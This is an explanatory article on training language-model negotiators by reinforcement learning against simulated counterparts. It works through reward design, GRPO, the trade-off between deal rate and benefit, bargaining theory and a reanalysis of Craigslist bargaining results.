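# Training language-model negotiators by reinforcement learning on simulated counterparts: own benefit against deals reached

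## How a language model is trained to negotiate, and how the result is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Given a goal and instructions, it can bargain on someone's behalf, for example over the price of a used item or the terms of a job. Reinforcement learning is one way to improve its bargaining. The model negotiates many times, receives a score after each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored higher than usual. Thousands of practice negotiations with people would be slow and expensive, so the other party, called the counterpart, is normally a second language model playing a role.

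Training negotiators by reinforcement learning predates today's chat models. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, trace it to work by English and Heeman in 2005. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reported that agents trained on human dialogues negotiated much better once they were trained to pursue their own goals rather than to imitate people. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested chat models as buyers and found that they often put reaching a deal ahead of its price, giving in within a few turns, revealing their limit or overspending. Rewarding the buyer's own gain discourages these habits, but it can also teach a buyer to hold out for terms that the seller refuses.

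### The bargain itself

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a used bicycle and its owner will accept no less than $60. These limits are called reservation prices. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on business-school exercises, derives reservation prices from each side's best alternative to agreement. For example, a buyer who can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $100 has no reason to pay more than that.

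Any price in the zone of possible agreement, here $60 to $100, leaves both parties at least as well off as no sale. The width of this range, $40, is the surplus that a deal divides between them. At $68 the buyer gains $32 and the seller $8, so the buyer captures 0.8 of the surplus. Changing the price within the range only moves money from one to the other, but if they fail to agree, the whole $40 is lost. Neither side knows the other's limit, so when a seller turns down $65, the buyer has to guess whether the seller is holding out for more or can't go that low.

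Now let the seller's limit be $120. No zone of possible agreement exists, so any price leaves at least one side worse off. At $110, for example, the buyer pays $10 too much and the seller receives $10 too little. Without a deal both end at zero, which is their best joint result, so they should not agree. Researchers include such cases on purpose. About 35% of the scenarios generated for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) offer no possible gain, and some capable models agree to a deal anyway. When OpenAI's o3 played the buyer, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations. Zhu and colleagues use a scenario in which the price limits overlap, but the buyer of a site insists on full freedom to use it and the seller insists on preserving its current use. They kept a model in their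 study only if every run of that scenario ended without a deal.

A high rate of agreement is therefore good only where agreement can benefit both sides. Unless stated otherwise, "deal rate" here means the share of negotiations that end in agreement, counting only those where a mutually acceptable deal exists.

### The training loop

Training changes the model's dialogue policy, the rule by which it chooses its next move or message from the conversation so far. In a language model, this rule assigns probabilities to the possible moves or messages. In a given position, the policy might counter at $65 most of the time, sometimes accept, and occasionally quit.

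Liu and colleagues trained a buyer in a loop that is typical of recent work. At each turn the model receives the conversation, its own private limit, the list price and a description of the product. It writes some private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal move, such as an offer at a stated price, an acceptance or an exit. A program deletes the reasoning and passes the rest to the simulated counterpart, which replies in the same format. The program needs the formal move to compute a reward, because a message such as "I was thinking of something around $70" may or may not be an offer.

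The episode ends when the two agree, when one side quits (a walk-away) or when the turns run out. If there is a deal, the buyer's reward is its gain divided by the surplus. Buying a bicycle at $68 gives a reward of 0.8, and buying it at $96 gives 0.1. This is an own-benefit reward because the seller's gain does not affect it. If either side walks away or the turns run out, the reward is 0, called the no-deal payoff. An offer above the buyer's own limit, or a badly formatted reply, ends the episode with a reward of −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop starts again with the adjusted model.

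Liu and colleagues also use a program to intercept any reply in which the simulated seller breaks its own price limit. Otherwise, a buyer could collect large rewards by provoking mistakes that a competent seller would never make.

Other experiments also reward behavior besides the bargain itself. Bergemann and colleagues add points for well-formed commands and for consistency, such as never accepting an offer worse than one the model had already rejected. Average reward in that experiment could therefore rise because of cleaner formatting, with no improvement in price.

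### What learns, and against whom

The reward can be used to train a separate planner instead of the model that writes the messages. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept their language model's weights fixed and trained a much smaller planner. The planner picks a strategy from a fixed list before each turn, and the large model writes a message to match. This takes little compute and works even with a commercial model whose weights outsiders cannot access, but the planner can only choose strategies on its list. Liu and colleagues trained the negotiating model itself, which can change its opening price, its wording and when it concedes.

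Reinforcement learning often follows a stage of imitation training, in which the model learns to reproduce example dialogues. Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself. They then split the transcripts into turns and trained two smaller Qwen3 models to produce each turn from everything before it. This taught the smaller models to give valid commands and make sensible offers before they received any reward for the outcome. A model that only imitates average negotiators will bargain about as well as they do. Liu and colleagues skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning.

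The counterpart can stay fixed or learn as well. Bergemann and colleagues trained against a fixed counterpart, GPT-4.1, so that the reward would mean the same thing from one week of training to the next. They also wanted to avoid a known failure in which two learners adapt to each other and settle into a degenerate routine. The drawback is that the model may learn the quirks of one opponent, so they also tested it against o3-mini, which was not used in training. In self-play, both sides learn, and each update to one changes the problem the other faces. Researchers use the term loosely, however. Deng and colleagues apply it to a conversation between two frozen models with different instructions.

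### From a reward to a changed policy

The algorithms in these experiments belong to the policy-gradient family. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the family to one expression, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(move | conversation)

Here π(move | conversation) is the probability that the policy gave to the move it made. The term with ∇, the gradient, is the direction to shift the weights to make that move more likely at that point in the conversation. A measures how well things turned out. The update makes the move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the shift is larger the further A is from zero.

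The raw reward is a poor choice for A. Buying a bicycle at $96 earns 0.1, and because that is positive, the update would encourage the buyer to pay $96 again. Raw rewards also vary widely between attempts, which makes the updates noisy. The usual remedy, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, is to subtract a baseline, ideally the reward the policy could expect in that situation, and use the difference, called the advantage, as A. This reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. With a baseline of 0.4, the $96 purchase has an advantage of −0.3 and becomes less likely. A failure to reach a deal has an advantage of −0.4, which is only slightly lower.

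The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

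In bargaining, the attempts in a group share the same item and the same two limits, so comparing them removes the effect of some bargains being easier than others. Bergemann and colleagues used groups of eight. If the surplus share is the only reward, and one of eight attempts at the bicycle ends in a deal at $68, worth 0.8, while the other seven fail, the group mean is 0.1. The squared distances from the mean are 0.49 for the deal and 0.01 for each failure. Their average is 0.07, and its square root is about 0.265. The deal's advantage is therefore 0.7 / 0.265, or about +2.65, and each failure's is −0.1 / 0.265, or about −0.38. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every word the model wrote in it, so a clumsy greeting in the successful attempt receives as much credit as the offer that led to the deal. GRPO also limits the size of each update and the model's drift from a reference copy.

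If the single deal had been worth only 0.1, its advantage would still be +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. When success is rare, GRPO therefore reinforces a bad bargain as strongly as a good one. If instead seven attempts had closed at 0.3 and one at 0.8, the advantages would again be −0.38 and +2.65, and GRPO would discourage the seven modest deals as strongly as it discouraged the seven failures. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group about how to reach a deal.

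### Three scores and the identity that links them

To evaluate a trained negotiator, researchers run it on fresh negotiations and report some or all of three figures. Deal rate is the share that end in agreement. Benefit per deal is the agent's average gain over the negotiations that end in agreement, leaving out the rest. Benefit per negotiation is its average gain over all of them, with failures counted as zero. For any one set of negotiations,

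benefit per negotiation = deal rate × benefit per deal

The table applies this to three invented buyers, each of whom bargains 100 times over the bicycle.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Price in each deal | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation | Seller's benefit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 95% | $88 | $12 | $11.40 | $26.60 |
| Firm | 70% | $72 | $28 | $19.60 | $8.40 |
| Extreme | 25% | $62 | $38 | $9.50 | $0.50 |

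The firm buyer makes a quarter fewer deals than the yielding buyer but still gets a much higher benefit per negotiation. At a price of $72, its benefit would be higher than the yielding buyer's at any deal rate above about 41%. The extreme buyer has the highest benefit per deal of the three but the lowest per negotiation. The last column shows a loss that the buyer's scores leave out. Between the first row and the second, the buyer gains $8.20 per negotiation and the seller loses $18.20, and the $10 difference is surplus lost to failed deals.

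The two scores also diverge in published results. *Learning to Sell* (2026) compares a trained seller with several general-purpose models. Of those models, GPT-5.4 closed the largest share of deals, but it earned less reward than the trained seller because it accepted some poor offers. The scores can also move together. In a tournament between untrained models, Bergemann and colleagues found that o3 as buyer had both the highest deal rate, 98.0%, and the largest share of surplus per deal, 47.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash came last on both, with 86.4% and 24.3%. The identity holds in both cases, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off.

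Multiplying the deal rate by the average share of the surplus won in each deal gives a way to check the reported rewards. In the main test of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort had a deal rate of 91.80% and took an average of 0.4380 of the surplus in each deal. The product is 0.4021, which matches the reported average reward. With reasoning switched off, the product is 0.3616 and the reported reward is 0.3540. The difference of 0.0076 is close to the 0.0078 expected from the 0.78% of negotiations in which the model overspent and received −1, so penalties lower the average reward below the average benefit per negotiation. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, 91.80% times 0.3266 is 0.300, but the reported reward is higher, at 0.3240. Penalties could only lower the reward, so at least one of those figures must rest on a different count or contain an error.

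Papers also use different units. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) separates reward, deal rate and benefit per deal, but it measures a seller's gain against the list price rather than the buyer's limit. If the bicycle's owner had advertised it at $110, a sale at $85 would score 0.5 on that scale and 0.625 as a share of the surplus.

Benefit per deal needs the most care, because it averages over a different set of deals when the deal rate changes. Suppose half of all sellers will go down to $60 and half only to $90, and a buyer with a limit of $100 always splits the surplus evenly. The buyer gains $20 from each seller in the first group and $5 from each in the second, an average of $12.50. If it then loses every deal with the second group but bargains as before with the first, its benefit per deal rises to $20, although it has not obtained a better price from anyone, and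 its benefit per negotiation falls from $12.50 to $10.

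## Why a better bargain can mean fewer deals

A buyer who does not know the lowest price the seller will accept must risk a refusal to try to pay less. For a single offer, one can calculate how much risk is worth taking.

Suppose the buyer values an item at 1 and makes one offer, p, which the seller either accepts or refuses. The seller accepts if p is at least its hidden limit, c. For the bicycle buyer with a limit of $100, an offer of 0.6 means $60. The buyer gains 1 − p from a deal and nothing from a refusal, so its benefit per negotiation is

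(1 − p) × P(c ≤ p)

where P(c ≤ p), the probability that the seller's limit is no higher than the offer, is also the deal rate. A higher offer raises the deal rate and lowers the gain from each deal.

Suppose c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1. An offer p in that range succeeds with probability (p − 0.2)/0.8, so the buyer's average benefit per negotiation is (1 − p)(p − 0.2)/0.8. This is zero at p = 0.2 and p = 1 and peaks halfway between, at p = 0.6. With an offer of 0.6, half the negotiations end in a deal, and the buyer's benefit averages 0.20 across all negotiations.

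At an offer of 0.6, the buyer gains as much as it loses by offering slightly more. Adding 0.01 wins over another 1.25% of sellers, and each of those deals is worth about 0.4, which adds 0.005 to the buyer's average benefit. But the buyer also pays 0.01 more to the 50% of sellers who would have accepted anyway, which costs 0.005. At 0.5, the same increase adds about 0.006 and costs about 0.004, so the buyer does better by offering more.

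| Offer | Deal rate | Buyer's benefit per deal | Buyer's benefit per negotiation | Seller's benefit per negotiation | Surplus lost per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

No seller here has a limit above 1, so a mutually acceptable price always exists. An offer of 1 closes every deal but earns the buyer nothing. If a buyer learns to offer 0.6 instead of 0.8, its deal rate falls from 75% to 50%, but its benefit per negotiation rises by a third. Training on own benefit reinforces this change, so a lower deal rate does not by itself mean that training has failed.

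As with the firm bicycle buyer, the sellers lose more (0.125 per negotiation) than the buyer gains (0.05). An offer of 0.6 loses half the deals but only a quarter of the available surplus, because the sellers who refuse it have the highest limits and so the least to gain from trading.

### A practice seller that gives in too easily

The buyer learns the best offer for the sellers it practises with, who may differ from the ones it meets later. Suppose the simulated sellers are too agreeable, with limits uniform on [0, 0.4]. Raising the offer increases the buyer's average earnings until it reaches 0.4, where every seller accepts and any further increase only adds to the price. The buyer therefore learns to offer 0.4, makes a deal in every practice negotiation and earns 0.60.

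The same offer closes 25% of negotiations when sellers have the real limits, from 0.2 to 1. It earns 0.15 per negotiation, a quarter less than the attainable 0.20. The mistake would not show in benefit per deal, which is 0.60 in both settings, while the best offer for the real limits would score only 0.40. More training with the same simulator would not help, since 0.4 is already the best offer to make to the simulated sellers.

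A simulated counterpart can also be too stubborn. If the practice limits are uniform on [0.6, 1], the buyer learns to offer 0.8. It then closes 75% of real negotiations, well above the 50% that the best offer would close, and again earns 0.15. A high deal rate after training can therefore also mean that the simulated counterpart was badly chosen.

With language models, the more obvious worry is excessive agreeableness. Some leading models accept losing deals, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to earlier training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Liu and colleagues use a program to block sales below the seller's limit, which removes one source of easy gains for the buyer. But a seller can still drop straight to its limit at the first complaint. A buyer trained on such sellers would learn to complain and wait, which may work poorly on other sellers.

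### What a penalty for failure changes

The obvious way to get more deals is to make failure costly. If the buyer loses d whenever a negotiation fails, it maximises

(1 − p) × P(c ≤ p) − d × (1 − P(c ≤ p))

With limits uniform on [0.2, 1] and a penalty d for failing to reach a deal, the buyer's best offer is 0.6 + d/2. A penalty of 0.2 raises the offer from 0.6 to 0.7 and the deal rate from 50% to 62.5%. The buyer's average gain, not counting the penalty, falls from 0.20 to 0.1875.

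That is a small loss for an extra 12.5 percentage points in the deal rate, because the buyer's benefit changes little near its peak. The loss grows faster than the penalty. Doubling d to 0.4 adds another 12.5 points to the deal rate but quadruples the buyer's loss, from 0.0125 to 0.05. Closing every deal requires a penalty of 0.8, which reduces the buyer's average gain to zero.

However, a penalty does not correct for an agreeable simulator. When the practice limits are uniform on [0, 0.4], the buyer already closes every deal by offering 0.4. It never fails in training, so it never incurs the penalty, and 0.4 remains its best offer whatever the size of d.

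The penalty can also lead the buyer to accept a loss when no price would benefit both sides. Because avoiding failure is worth d to the buyer, it bargains as if the item were worth 1 + d. With d = 0.2, it would rather pay 1.15 to a seller whose limit is 1.1 than leave without a deal, since losing 0.15 on the purchase is better than a penalty of 0.2. Liu and colleagues set the no-deal payoff to 0, which corresponds to d = 0 and creates no such incentive.

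### Several rounds, concessions and persuasion

Real negotiations rarely consist of one offer. Suppose the buyer offers 0.4, then 0.6 if the seller refuses, then 0.8, and each seller accepts the first offer that meets its limit. A quarter of the sellers accept at each price, and the last quarter refuse all three. The deal rate is 75% and the average gain is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.30, compared with 50% and 0.20 for the best single offer. The benefit per deal is 0.40 in both cases. In general, n evenly spaced offers give a deal rate of n/(n + 1) and an average gain of 0.4 × n/(n + 1), so with enough rounds the trade-off disappears.

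Bergemann and colleagues call this price discrimination because sellers with different limits end up with different prices. A buyer that opens at 0.8 cannot find out which sellers would have accepted 0.4. In the researchers' tournament, opening aggressively and then conceding in measured steps was associated with the best results on both surplus share and deal rate, and the most accommodating buyer had the worst.

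The weak point is the assumption that sellers accept the first adequate offer. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that the other side may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a more generous one. If every seller knows that an offer of 0.8 is coming and loses nothing by waiting for it, nobody sells for less. The buyer still closes 75% of its negotiations but earns only 0.15, less than it would get from a single offer of 0.6 that sellers believed to be final.

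Wolitzky also solves a case in which waiting is costly and one side makes offers indefinitely. Let δ be the value of a deal one round from now as a fraction of its value today. Applied to this buyer, whose largest possible gain is 0.8, the solution has it open with an offer that would leave it

0.8 × √(1 − δ) × (1 − √(1 − δ)) / δ

When δ is close to zero, this comes to 0.4, and the buyer offers 0.6 as before. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, the buyer first offers about 0.81, and if the reduction is 1%, about 0.93. This is an instance of the Coase conjecture, according to which a bargainer who cannot commit to a final offer concedes nearly everything as the loss from delay becomes small. Extra rounds then lead to more deals and a smaller benefit for the buyer.

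The conclusion changes again if sellers can leave for something of value elsewhere. Wolitzky notes that the proposer then makes its best single offer and any seller who refuses it leaves at once, as in the one-offer model.

The results therefore depend heavily on whether counterparts anticipate concessions. A person who deals with the buyer regularly can remember that it always raises its offer, but a simulated seller that starts each negotiation afresh has no record of earlier ones.

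Persuasion instead changes what the seller will accept. A seller who learns that similar bicycles are selling cheaply nearby may lower its limit. If a good argument lowers every limit by 0.1, the deal rate rises to about 56% and the buyer's benefit rises to 0.253, even though the best single offer falls to 0.55.

Resentment has the opposite effect. If every seller resents and refuses any offer less than 0.1 above its limit, the best offer rises to 0.65, but the deal rate falls to about 44% and the benefit to 0.153. A low opening can also end the conversation before the buyer can raise its offer. Suppose half of the remaining sellers leave after each refusal. The sequence 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 then closes about 44% of negotiations and earns about 0.21, which is slightly more than the buyer earns with one offer of 0.6, but with fewer deals. People sometimes walk away from terms that would have benefited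 them, and a buyer trained on a simulator that never does so would learn to open too low.

A reward for a single negotiation leaves out its effect on later dealings. A seller who feels cheated may refuse to deal again or may warn others. If a failed negotiation loses the buyer 0.2 in future business, the offer of 0.7 that a penalty of 0.2 produces is the right one. The penalty does not account for damage from deals that close on terms the seller later regrets.

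### The negotiator's dilemma

Researchers of human bargaining have long recognised a wider version of this trade-off, usually called the negotiator's dilemma. In *Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius describe an "inescapable tension" between cooperative moves that create value for everyone and competitive moves that claim it for oneself.

They illustrate it with a metallurgist, Les Winston, whose former employer is suing him over a production process. He has since found a far better one, which would make the employer's planned new plant obsolete. Both would gain from a joint venture. But the employer thinks he is bluffing about the new process, and to prove that it exists he would have to reveal a secret that the employer could steal. A friend suggests that he offer a 60% royalty on his current process, more than the 50% the employer is demanding. Only someone about to abandon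 that process could afford such an offer, so it would make his claim credible without revealing the secret.

The bicycle buyer faces a simpler version of the same problem. If it reveals that it will pay $100, the seller learns that a deal is possible but also has reason to ask for the full $100. Hiding the limit protects the buyer's share but makes it harder to discover that a deal is possible. A similar problem arises over time in a formal model from *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001). When parties can make misleading offers to claim value instead of creating it, the early rounds may end in impasse.

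Liu and colleagues describe a choice between securing a deal and getting the most out of it. That fits bargaining over price alone, which Zhu and colleagues describe as close to splitting a fixed pie, because there is little value to create beyond reaching a deal. When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can also waste value within a deal, so value can be lost even at a deal rate of 100%. For example, they might split every item equally although each side cares about different ones.

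### Lost deals that no procedure can avoid

In the one-offer model, the buyer could always close the deal by paying 1. Bargainers often lack that option, because neither knows whether any price would suit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both, if both sides join voluntarily, pursue their own interests as well as they can, and receive no outside subsidy. The theorem assumes that each side's limit is private and independent of the other's, that the ranges of possible limits overlap, and that each side cares only about its expected gain.

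Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a proof that no voluntary procedure can close every worthwhile deal without outside money. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's stated limit and the seller receives the buyer's. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60, the buyer pays $60 and the seller receives $100. Neither can improve its price by lying, so honesty is each side's best policy whatever the other does, and every worthwhile deal goes through. But each side receives the full $40 surplus, which the deal creates only once, so somebody has to supply another $40. Entry fees cannot cover the shortfall, because the buyers and sellers with the least to gain would refuse to pay enough. Any other procedure that closed every worthwhile deal would have to give the parties the same incentives and would have the same shortfall.

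If both limits are uniform on [0, 1], the smallest subsidy that would work is 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, a procedure that yields the most total surplus completes a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One such procedure is the sealed-offer game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's best strategy is to bid two-thirds of its limit plus 1/12, and the seller's is to ask for two-thirds of its limit plus 1/4. A buyer with a limit of 0.6 therefore bids about 0.48, a seller with a limit of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

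According to Ausubel and colleagues, players in this game obtain 84% of the possible gains, but 7/32 of all pairs miss a worthwhile deal. Only half of all pairs have anything to gain, so 9/16 of worthwhile deals, or about 56%, are made. Even a procedure designed to maximise total surplus can leave nearly half of the possible deals unmade, though most of these are small. Extra rounds do not remove the problem, because the theorem also applies to bargaining over time when both sides discount delay at the same rate.

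Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may still be possible when the two limits are correlated, as they could be if both depend on a product's list price. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that it is also possible when the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. The theorem also does not determine how many deals must fail. That number depends on the range of limits, and it is small when most pairs have a lot to gain. The near-perfect deal rate of o3 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament is therefore consistent with the theorem, which also does not cover counterparts that give away their limits or accept a loss.

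### Three explanations for a falling deal rate

Suppose a buyer offered 0.8 before training, closing 75% of its negotiations for an average benefit of 0.15 per negotiation. If it now offers 0.6, it closes only 50% but earns an average of 0.20. That is optimal toughness, since any other single offer would earn less.

If the trained buyer offers 0.4 because its practice sellers were too agreeable, it has learned to bargain hard from sellers unlike the real ones. Its benefit against real sellers is 0.15, the same as before training, so researchers who compared only that score would see no change. They can detect the mistake by comparing its benefit of 0.60 in practice with its 0.15 against sellers not used in training.

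A buyer that offers 0.1 to sellers with minimum prices between 0.2 and 1 closes no deals during training or afterwards. It has simply failed to learn, and the failure can persist because an offer of 0.15 earns no more reward than one of 0.1, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

Low reward during training is a warning sign but not proof of failure, because even the best possible offer earns little from sellers with high limits. To tell whether training has failed, researchers need to know the counterparts' limits and responses to offers, so that they can calculate what the best policy would have earned.

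## Craigslist price bargaining with a trained strategy planner

Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning helped their buyer get better prices but made it lose some deals. Their system, PPDPP (plug-and-play dialogue policy planner), used a frozen language model, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, to write its messages. Later models have long overtaken that version, but researchers have kept reusing the experiment's test cases and scores. The published results are also detailed enough to test Deng and colleagues' explanation for the lost deals.

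### The listings and the benefit score

The cases come from CraigslistBargain, a public dataset from 2018 in which pairs of people bargain over items advertised on Craigslist. It has 6,682 conversations, which average 9.2 turns according to Zhan and colleagues. Deng and colleagues used the human conversations only for imitation training. For reinforcement learning and testing, they used only each item's description, its list price and the price the buyer hopes to pay. They tested on 188 cases.

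One case is a used mattress with a list price of $150 and a buyer's target of $135. The benefit score is

(list price − price paid) / (list price − buyer's target)

Paying $145 scores 0.33, $137.50 scores 0.83, and $135 scores 1. A failed negotiation scores 0, so averaging the scores over all cases gives the benefit per negotiation. Researchers call this score the sale-to-list ratio, although it is not the sale price divided by the list price. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) attributes the score to work from 2019 and gives separate versions for buyers and sellers.

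The formula uses the buyer's target, which is what the buyer hopes to pay, and the list price, which is what the seller asks. Neither is a reservation price. The simulated seller receives no minimum price, so the size of the surplus and the buyer's share of it are unknown. Deal rates on this dataset therefore cover every case. A dollar saved also raises the score more when the two prices are close together. Saving a dollar on the mattress adds 0.067, but it would add only 0.013 if the buyer's target had been $75.

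A seller agent learns to agree too readily if its reward ignores the lowest price it should accept. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a seller on Craigslist scenarios and rewards it with the agreed price divided by the list price, or 0 if there is no deal. Suppose this seller can take 70% of the list price now or hold out for 80%. Under this reward, holding out is better only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. If the seller's lowest acceptable price were 60% of the list price and the reward counted only the gain above that, holding out would be better whenever it succeeded more than half the time.

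### One planner and three copies of ChatGPT

The planner is RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to train with little compute. At each turn it reads the conversation and chooses one of 11 strategies, such as asking a question, proposing a counter price, or agreeing or disagreeing with the seller's proposal. Each strategy has a fixed instruction, such as "Please propose a new price or a new price range." One copy of ChatGPT plays the buyer and writes a short sentence that follows the instruction. The planner does not set the price, and it cannot end the negotiation because Deng and colleagues left out the dataset's four labels for doing so.

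A second copy of ChatGPT plays the seller. Its prompt contains the item's description and the list price, and tells it to try to sell at that price. After each turn, a third copy judges whether the two have reached a deal and, if so, at what price. Because its answers vary, the system samples ten of them, counts each "deal" as 1 and each "no deal" as −1, and averages them. The negotiation ends in a deal only if the average is 1.0, so all ten answers must be "deal".

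When a deal closes, the planner's reward is the benefit score. Every turn that leaves the negotiation unfinished earns −0.1, and the conversation stops after eight turns. Leaving aside a very slight discount on rewards over time, a deal with score s on turn t earns a total of

s − 0.1 × (t − 1)

In the mattress case, the trained planner first had the buyer ask for a lower price, and the seller came down to $145. The planner then chose "disagree" three times in a row, and on the fifth turn the buyer accepted $137.50. That deal earns 0.83 − 0.4 = 0.43. Accepting $145 on the second turn would have earned 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.23, so holding out earned more despite the extra turns.

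The planner receives seven penalties of −0.1 before the final turn of a failed negotiation, but its reward on that turn is unclear. The general method uses the average of the judge's ten answers, which is −1 when all of them are "no deal", while the appendix on negotiation defines the reward only through the agreed price. Under either definition, failure lowers the training reward far more than the benefit score, where it counts as zero. The training reward therefore reflects more than the planner's own benefit, and it should push the planner towards making deals.

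The planner first learned to imitate the strategies that people had used, then trained on 1,000 practice negotiations. The updates used the total reward without subtracting a baseline.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The table gives results for four versions of the buyer. Dividing benefit per negotiation by deal rate gives the benefit per deal, which Deng and colleagues did not report.

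| Buyer | Deals out of 188 | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, no planner | 72 | 38.30% | 0.41 | 0.1588 |
| Planner with imitation only | 125 | 66.49% | 0.34 | 0.2280 |
| Planner with reinforcement learning only | 117 | 62.23% | 0.54 | 0.3354 |
| Planner with imitation, then reinforcement learning | 115 | 61.17% | 0.55 | 0.3376 |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the benefit per negotiation by almost half and lowered the deal rate by 5.3 percentage points. The benefit per deal rose from 0.34 to 0.55. For the mattress, that would lower the price paid from about $145 to about $142.

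The planner trained further must have obtained better prices, because losing its worst deals cannot explain its higher benefit per deal. Its scores across all 188 cases add up to about 63, compared with about 43 for the imitation planner. If the imitation planner had lost ten deals worth nothing and kept the rest unchanged, its total would have stayed the same and its benefit per deal would have risen only to 0.37.

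The loss of deals is less certain. If the two test runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the drop, and the results would be compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. Because both planners faced the same 188 cases, a case-by-case comparison could settle the matter, but Deng and colleagues published only the totals. If the planners' outcomes differed in only 20 cases, with 15 deals lost and 5 gained, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If they differed in 60, with 35 lost and 25 gained, it would do so about a quarter of the time.

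The evidence for the gain in benefit is stronger. The gain is 0.110, and its standard error is at most about 0.046 if all scores lie between 0 and 1. Neither calculation accounts for possible variation between training runs.

Whether reinforcement learning lowered the deal rate also depends on the starting point. Without imitation, it raised the deal rate by 24 percentage points over plain prompting and more than doubled the benefit. The final scores after reinforcement learning were almost the same with or without imitation. Imitation alone produced a planner that agreed often and on poor terms, so almost any improvement in price over that planner could come with fewer deals.

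Better prices also did not require reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues tested ProCoT, a prompting method in which ChatGPT analyses the state of the bargaining before it chooses a strategy. When they gave it the planner's written instructions for each strategy, it closed 104 deals with a benefit per negotiation of 0.3059. That is a benefit per deal of 0.55, the same as the fully trained planner's. The trained planner's advantage over this buyer was 11 more deals, which is also within sampling error.

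### Did the seller become less willing?

Deng and colleagues expected the drop in deals because pursuing one's own benefit "inevitably downgrades the deal willingness of the seller". This is plausible, but they inferred it from the deal rate and did not measure willingness.

The set-up records every failure as a conversation that reached eight turns without a deal. In the mattress negotiation, the buyer with no planner revealed its $135 budget at once, the seller stayed at $150, and the buyer gave up on the fourth turn. The two then thanked each other and said goodbye until the turns ran out. The set-up would have recorded the same result if the seller had been about to accept on the ninth turn.

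Refusing a price uses up a turn, so a planner that often refuses will reach the turn limit more often even if the seller is as willing to make a deal as before. In the mattress example, the seller became more flexible as the buyer kept refusing, moving from $145 to $140 and then to $137.50. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting the failed conversations run longer, or by asking the simulated seller at the end what it would have accepted.

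The planner did better on its own reward even though it closed fewer deals. The average conversation grew only from 5.57 to 5.62 turns, which lowers the reward by about 0.005. Even if each failure also carried an extra penalty of 1, the additional failures would lower it by about 0.053. Together, these reductions are smaller than the 0.110 rise in benefit. There is no sign in these figures that training broke down. We cannot tell from them whether the planner was as tough as it should have been, because that depends on prices the seller would have accepted, which nobody recorded.

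The quality of the judge affected the benefit more than the number of deals. When Deng and colleagues computed the reward from one sampled answer from the judge instead of ten, the benefit per negotiation fell from 0.3376 to 0.2623, but the planner closed only three fewer deals. With a single answer, the reward is less precise in separating good outcomes from mediocre ones.

### Different buyers and human raters

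Deng and colleagues also replaced the model that writes the buyer's messages, keeping ChatGPT as seller and judge. With the open-weight models Vicuna-13B or LLaMA-2-13B, the buyer earned more benefit than with ChatGPT but closed fewer deals. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily. The planner's instruction to propose a counter price doesn't specify a figure, and ChatGPT tends to pick one close to the prices already under discussion. How hard the buyer bargains therefore depends on the model that writes the messages as well as on the planner.

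Three human raters compared responses from PPDPP with those from three prompted systems. Overall, they preferred PPDPP to ProCoT in 27% of comparisons and ProCoT to PPDPP in 21%, with the rest tied. They preferred PPDPP to ICL-AIF, a method in which another model coaches the buyer, in 62% of comparisons and ICL-AIF to PPDPP in 4%. The raters also judged how persuasive, coherent and natural the responses were.

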